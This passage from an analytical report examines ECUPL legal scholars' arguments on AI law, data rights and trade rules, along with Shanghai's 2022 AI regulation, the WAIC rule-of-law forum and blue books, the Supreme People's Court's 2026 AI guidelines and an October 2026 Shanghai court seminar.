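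Liu's objection to the word "generation" is strong, since a driver who faces an unfair insurance algorithm can already appeal to equality and privacy. But existing rights may still need new content, such as an explanation of an automated decision, and Ma could give up the numbering and still make that point. It is harder to settle who owes the duty, because human rights traditionally bind states first, while carmakers and AI developers are mostly companies. A legislature would still have to write duties for those companies.

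### Han Xuzhi on the scope of an AI law

Han Xuzhi deals with those duties more directly. In May 2024 he contributed to *人工智能法* (2024), a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues in Beihang University's social science journal. The contributors largely agreed that China needed an AI law and argued about its contents, although the subtitle framed the topic as whether such a law was necessary and feasible. Han, by then vice-dean of ECUPL's Digital Rule of Law Institute, wrote on which activities the law should cover.

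He wants the law to cover every stage of AI development, provision and use. He contrasts this with the EU's focus on systems placed on the market or put into service. The law would also apply to activities abroad that might affect China's national security, public interest or individual rights. He argues that law can't regulate a technology as such, so the AI law would regulate people's conduct in making and using AI products and services.

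Han then proposes four exemptions. Pure scientific research would be exempt so that university laboratories don't have to carry out risk assessments meant for commercial developers. Free, open-source models would be exempt because their providers can't easily control how others use them and because the industry depends on sharing. Personal and household use would come under the Civil Code, and military AI under separate rules.

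The first two exemptions matter most for advanced AI. Han bases them on whether work leads to a product or service and whether the provider gives it away, but not on how capable the system is. A powerful model could therefore be exempt because it was free or never left the laboratory. Han's exemptions would be safer with a capability threshold like those in the *Science* paper that Gao Qiqi signed.

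Other contributors would leave the dispute over data for later. Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law advised the drafters to leave gaps where scholars hadn't agreed, and gave data property as an example. If legislators followed this advice, an AI law could pass without settling the question Gao Fuping focuses on.

### Dai Yihan on world trade rules

A national AI law would also have to fit China's trade commitments. Dai Yihan of ECUPL's International Law School argues in *国际贸易法视域下的人工智能规制* (2023) that World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements cover AI even though they don't mention it. WTO panels have applied the agreement on services to those supplied electronically, and they interpret governments' commitments in light of new technology.

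AI is hard to classify under trade rules. Goods and services come under different agreements, and a government must give foreign service providers full market access only in sectors where it has promised to do so. A self-driving car is a product, but the software that drives it may be a service. An AI legal adviser might count as a legal service, a data service or online content, and its classification could decide whether a government may keep it out.

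Dai also asks whether governments could exclude AI on moral grounds. She uses the "Moral Machine", an online experiment in which people in 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People in East Asia and the West weighed young and old lives differently. A government might therefore reject a foreign car because its programming offended local morals. WTO rules allow measures to protect public morals, but the government would have to show that the concern was real and the measure necessary, because otherwise it could justify almost any trade barrier on moral grounds.

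She nevertheless thinks governments have good reason to regulate imported AI. Volvo's self-driving system had learned to avoid large animals in Sweden but couldn't cope with kangaroos in Australia. She favours international rules agreed among willing governments, since the WTO's need for consensus has stalled its negotiations. Her model is the digital economy agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, which China has applied to join. Its AI provisions are easy to accept, partly because they may not be binding.

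Dai advises China to help write international AI standards and to keep using WTO dispute settlement against American chip controls. The first is more practical because the WTO's appeal body had no members when she wrote, so a losing government could block a ruling by appealing.

### How far should law restrain developers?

The four scholars would put the main restraint in different places. Gao Fuping would let developers gather and combine data fairly freely, and intervene when a use threatened someone's basic rights. Ma's approach could restrain developers more, since a human right usually outweighs a company's convenience, but that depends largely on the duties legislators attach to the right. Han would regulate commercial development from the start but exempt research and free open-source models. Dai focuses mainly on limiting governments, which may restrain developers as long as they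 don't discriminate against foreign ones or restrict trade more than necessary.

Gao Fuping and Ma disagree most clearly about the driver. Ma's approach gives the driver a claim because data and algorithms now shape ordinary life, whereas Gao Fuping thinks that dependence on data is a reason not to let one person withhold it. Han's proposal could fit either view, because an AI law can leave personal information to existing statutes.

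The loss of human control that worries Gao Qiqi plays little part in these arguments. Dai expressly limited her analysis to narrow AI, which she considered the only kind that existed in 2023. Han mentions national security and public safety, but his exemptions don't distinguish harmless programs from dangerous ones.

### Does the field invent its problems?

Liu Yanhong, a criminal law scholar then at Southeast University in Nanjing, attacked much of this field in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019). She accused legal scholars of calling ordinary machines "AI", inventing false problems and offering policy advice in place of legal reasoning. Some had discussed theft from cash machines as an AI problem, although China has had them since 1987. Others worried about the legal status of Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. Liu regarded Sophia as a publicity stunt.

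She was particularly scathing about the idea of punishing robots. She argued that deleting a program or scrapping a machine is already a normal repair, and that a machine that feels no pain can't suffer a punishment. In her view, AI hadn't challenged the foundations of law, and scholars only had to apply existing doctrine to new situations.

Her criticism of robot punishment still holds up well, but her account of the technology does not. She described AI in the courts mostly as transcription and search, and dismissed machine writing as the mechanical combination of words. Courts now hear disputes about generative AI, such as the Guangzhou case. That case also gives her some support, because the court could rely partly on the familiar idea of reasonable care.

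Of the ECUPL scholars, Ma is the most vulnerable to Liu's charge of inventing problems, because critics of digital human rights say much the same about his new category. Gao Fuping's problem is clearly real, since companies were paying fines over consent before he wrote. Han agrees with Liu that law governs people, not machines.

Liu's attack appeared in the Shanghai journal *Oriental Law*, and one of the journal's editors, Sun Jianwei, answered it in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (2026). He argued that technology can change very quickly, that it is better to start research early than to have none when a problem arrives, and that debate would in time separate real problems from false ones. Song and Zhao also want the field to continue, but with a firmer basis in legal theory and closer attention to practice.

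Sun concedes much of Liu's case. He complains that many authors list the risks of each new technology and then propose remedies that don't match them, and that journals favour fashionable subjects because they attract citations. By his count, digital law rose from 8.9% of law articles in China's leading journals in 2016 to 23.4% in 2024. His admission that much of this work is repetitive is more credible because the subject fills his own journal, which gives him an interest in defending it.

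## What part have they played in Shanghai's AI rules, courts and World AI Conference?

ECUPL helped edit a yearly book on AI and law that developed alongside Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). In October 2026, it also helped the city's high court run a seminar on AI and intellectual property. Its role in the city's AI rules is harder to establish because legislation doesn't list its authors.

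### The 2022 AI regulation and the data regulation before it

On 22 September 2022 the standing committee of Shanghai's people's congress passed *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), a local regulation on promoting the AI industry. It took effect on 1 October, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Most of its 72 articles direct city departments to support the industry with computing power, data, money and places to test products. The chapter on governance and safety has seven articles.

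The regulation defines AI as the theories, methods, technologies and applications that use computers, or machines they control, to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive their surroundings, and acquire and use knowledge to get the best result. A later article ties this definition to the technologies in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, from machine learning and language processing to virtual reality. The regulation therefore covers chatbots, although legislators wrote it before most people had used one. It also covers virtual-reality headsets, and its definition doesn't help officials tell a minor product from a dangerous one.

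The regulation's stated principles are to put people first, use technology for good, drive development through innovation and let the market lead. Article 65 has more practical effect because it sorts products and services by risk. High-risk ones go on a list, and officials review whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. Providers of medium- and low-risk ones disclose information beforehand, and officials step in afterwards if something goes wrong. The article doesn't define high risk and leaves the details to the city government. A company selling software that ranks job applicants couldn't tell from the regulation alone which group its product belonged to. It would know only that employers using AI in recruitment may not set discriminatory conditions.

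Legislators left a good deal of room for trial and error. Under Article 9, people and companies may innovate in any way that the law doesn't expressly forbid, and the city's industry department is to explore a "negative list" for AI research and applications. Article 65 adds regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. It also lets departments list minor violations that they will handle with guidance instead of a penalty. But Article 67 bans, among other things, products that endanger public safety, invade privacy or discriminate against users, and the use of algorithms to charge consumers unfair prices.

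An ethics committee of experts writes guidelines, advises departments and assesses the possible risks of AI in sensitive areas such as health and public safety. It has no stated power to stop a product. Article 16 only encourages developers to submit assessments of algorithms that affect the public interest and to explain them in terms the public can understand. Shanghai's regulation lacks the safety cases and capability thresholds in the *Science* paper that Gao Qiqi signed. The closest it comes to his concern about loss of control is the requirement that high-risk products be "controllable".

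The standing committee had already passed a Shanghai data regulation in November 2021. It protects both people's rights in their personal information and the lawful property interests that companies gain from processing data. Two of its provisions directly concern AI. Companies may not use automated decisions about people to set unreasonably different prices, and places such as shopping centres and housing estates may not make facial recognition the only way in. The 2022 regulation builds on the commercial side by promising AI companies more public data in fields such as health and autonomous driving, and by encouraging them to sell data products through the Shanghai Data Exchange.

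### Looking for ECUPL's hand in the text

The text of Shanghai's AI regulation names no drafters or advisers, so it doesn't show whether anyone from ECUPL or any other university had a part in it. The best evidence would be a record that a scholar drafted a rule or formally advised the drafters. A study that the legislature commissioned would be weaker evidence, and an invitation to comment on a draft would be weaker still. An article that a professor publishes after the vote shows only an interest in the subject.

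The regulation does give scholars a role after its adoption. Besides the ethics committee, Article 7 sets up a committee of experts from universities, research institutes and companies to advise the city government on major AI decisions. An ECUPL professor with a seat on either body would advise on how Shanghai carries out the regulation, but the seat wouldn't mean the professor had helped write it.

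Without names, one can only compare wording. Article 18 deals with Gao Fuping's subject. It supports AI companies in developing and using the data their applications generate, and in trading the resulting products to create value and share the gains. Four years earlier, Gao had argued that companies should be able to use information about people for lawful purposes, and that the law should concentrate on harmful uses. Article 18, read together with the bans in Article 67, looks rather like his approach.

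City officials had simpler reasons to encourage trade in data, whether or not they had read Gao Fuping. In 2020 the central government declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and told local governments to develop markets for it. Shanghai had since opened a data exchange that needed business.

Article 18 also lacks the most distinctive part of his theory, the replacement of individual control over personal information with social control. It requires companies to act lawfully, which includes respecting the rights that the 2021 national law gives individuals. The article repeats only a widely held aim, which is weaker evidence of his influence than a distinctive idea would be. Even a distinctive idea might have reached the draft through someone else.

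The expert draft of a national AI law that Zhang and colleagues wrote with Han Xuzhi appeared in March 2024, almost 18 months after Shanghai's regulation, so it can't have shaped the city's text. Any borrowing would have been from Shanghai's regulation. The same is true of the negative list in the rival model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, though the city's and the academy's drafters could both have taken that idea from foreign investment policy, where Shanghai's free-trade zone had used a negative list since 2013.

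### The rule-of-law forum and its blue books

Article 11 of the AI regulation names WAIC as a platform for international cooperation on developing and governing AI. By then, the conference had included an event for lawyers for four years. The Shanghai Law Society, the city's association of legal scholars and practitioners, organises the event. Its leading figure in the early years was Cui Yadong, a former president of Shanghai's high court who went on to head the society.

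The event began in 2018 as a symposium on AI and the rule of law, according to Cui in *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2022)*. Participants issued a "Shanghai Initiative" with 14 proposals on the conceptual framework for future law, legal support for AI development, teaching and research, and international cooperation. In 2019, the organisers renamed it the World Artificial Intelligence Conference Rule of Law Forum.

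At the start of 2019 Cui also proposed a blue book, an annual survey of AI law in China and abroad. He brought in ECUPL as a main editor, along with the Law Society, Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and a Tsinghua University research institute in Zhejiang. Ye Qing, then ECUPL's president, became an associate editor. The editorial committee for the 2022 edition also included Liu Xianquan, a criminal lawyer at ECUPL. These editorial roles are the firmest evidence of the university's role at the forum, but they show institutional involvement and don't establish that Ye wrote any of the book.

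Individual ECUPL scholars' contributions are much harder to trace. The table of contents credits every chapter to Cui, including one that summarises the views expressed at the 2021 forum. The acknowledgements list 35 participating writers without their affiliations. ECUPL's best-known writers on AI governance, Gao Qiqi, Gao Fuping, Ma Changshan, Han Xuzhi and Dai Yihan, are neither on that list nor among this edition's editors. One of the two academic advisers was Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who later signed the *Science* paper with Gao Qiqi.

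The 2022 edition is mainly a reference work, with long chapters listing laws, policies, research projects, papers, court cases and uses of AI in legal work. It also has special reports that argue a position. One offers legislative proposals on algorithms, and another makes the case for AI law as an academic discipline, which would benefit a law university. The editors also publish an index that scores the development of AI law in China, partly on subjective indicators. Cui calls it the first in the world and reports that experts think highly of it, but he was rating a legal community in which he and his fellow editors held senior posts.

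City officials valued the series enough to make it one of seven actions in a 2019 plan to turn Shanghai into a leading centre for AI. A July 2021 agreement with the publisher Springer Nature gave it an English edition. This doesn't show whether officials used the book when they wrote the 2022 regulation. They could have found it useful, since it gathers other places' rules in one volume, but using a compilation this way usually leaves little trace in the final text.

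Cui was still chief editor of the 2024 edition. He has since given up the presidency of the Law Society, and Jiang Ping held the post by September 2026, according to Wang Xianle (2026), in *2026东方法治论坛在上海举行*. Wang's article covers the society's Oriental Rule of Law Forum, which is separate from the similarly named WAIC event. That year the forum dealt with legal services for Chinese companies abroad. Shanghai University of Political Science and Law helped to organise it, and Jia Yu, the president of Shanghai's high court, attended. The society's events give professors regular access to senior judges, whatever the topic.

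#### Other forums at WAIC in 2025 and 2026

China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, which is easily confused with ECUPL, co-hosted one of WAIC's several AI governance forums on 27 July 2025. The forum was about global AI policy. Its organisers, who did not include ECUPL, launched a map of AI rules around the world and a platform for research on coordinating them, according to China Daily's *Conference emphasizes need to bolster cross-border AI governance* (2025).

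Gao Qiqi contributed to the 2026 conference, but as a Fudan professor. He worked on *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), a Fudan University centre's AI governance index, prepared for a WAIC forum on global governance and sustainable development. The index takes the perspective of the Global South and opens by discussing the approach of artificial general intelligence and the urgency of governing AI. That opening fits his warning that general-purpose AI may arrive sooner than expected, but it may not be his, because he shared the work with Chen Zhimin, a Fudan vice-president and the centre's executive director, and three other core colleagues.

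### The courts and the questions they left open

Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6% more than in 2024 (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*). On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes, an "opinion" of 24 articles.

The opinion bases liability on fault. AI providers may be liable if they learn that their system has produced infringing content and fail to act in time, according to CADE Project's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained the opinion on state television. In excerpts China Daily printed as *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), he said that making a digital double of a person requires that person's permission, and that courts can order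 a stop to an infringement before a lawsuit ends. He also said that the driver, manufacturer and seller would share liability after a crash involving driver assistance.

*Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026), a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, describes how the court set up a group in 2025 to draft the opinion. The group consulted local courts, government bodies, industry and selected scholars, but not the general public. The court's research office led the work, and its intellectual property division contributed heavily. The post doesn't name the scholars or the local courts, so it's unclear whether the group consulted anyone from ECUPL or any Shanghai judges.

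The drafters couldn't agree on everything, and the Monitor reports that they left out the questions of whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether training a model on copyrighted works is fair use. The second question matters a great deal to developers, who may have copied millions of works before a court answers it.

#### The October seminar

Shanghai's high court took up part of this unfinished business within weeks. Its seminar on the judicial protection of intellectual property in AI had ECUPL as co-organiser, according to People's Court Daily's *上海：以法治引领人工智能产业创新发展* (2026). The participants discussed three topics:

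- how courts should decide whether AI-generated content infringes someone's rights;
- the legal problems of data used to train AI models;
- the liability of AI platforms and its effect on the industry.

More than 50 people took part, including specialists from the high courts of Beijing, Guangdong and the Yangtze Delta region, officials from Shanghai's city departments, and scholars from Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tongji, China University of Political Science and Law, and ECUPL. People's Court Daily names no individual speakers and attributes no view to ECUPL's scholars. Its list of participants includes no AI companies, publishers or artists, who would be the parties to lawsuits over training data.

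The seminar's discussion clearly overlaps with the Supreme People's Court's opinion, but the newspaper's report doesn't mention the opinion, and the seminar came too late to affect it. Judges are more likely to draw on both in future cases. Shanghai's judges now need to apply the opinion's rules on platform liability, but they have no national rule on training data. The Supreme People's Court has left room to add guidance through its database of model cases and its internal question-and-answer service for judges. The seminar's organisers wanted courts to draw rules from typical cases. A well-reasoned Shanghai judgment on training data could enter the national database and guide judges elsewhere long before the legislature acts.

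Ruan Kaixin and Huang Xinyu of ECUPL have proposed a test for such a case, which would judge the legality of training by what the system generally produces. A Shanghai judge who adopted it would need evidence about a model's output as a whole, not just the few images or passages that a claimant brought to court. Developers hold most of that evidence, so the judge would also have to decide who must produce it.

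The organisers' language suggests that the court wants to help the industry as well as settle disputes. They called for a move from "adaptive" to "leading" protection, meaning that courts should set expectations for AI companies early instead of adjusting to each new technology. They also promised closer cooperation with universities, which could give ECUPL more joint research and more chances to put arguments to the judges who will hear the first cases. Its scholars would be most useful to those judges if they were also willing to say when a rule that suits developers is unfair to authors.
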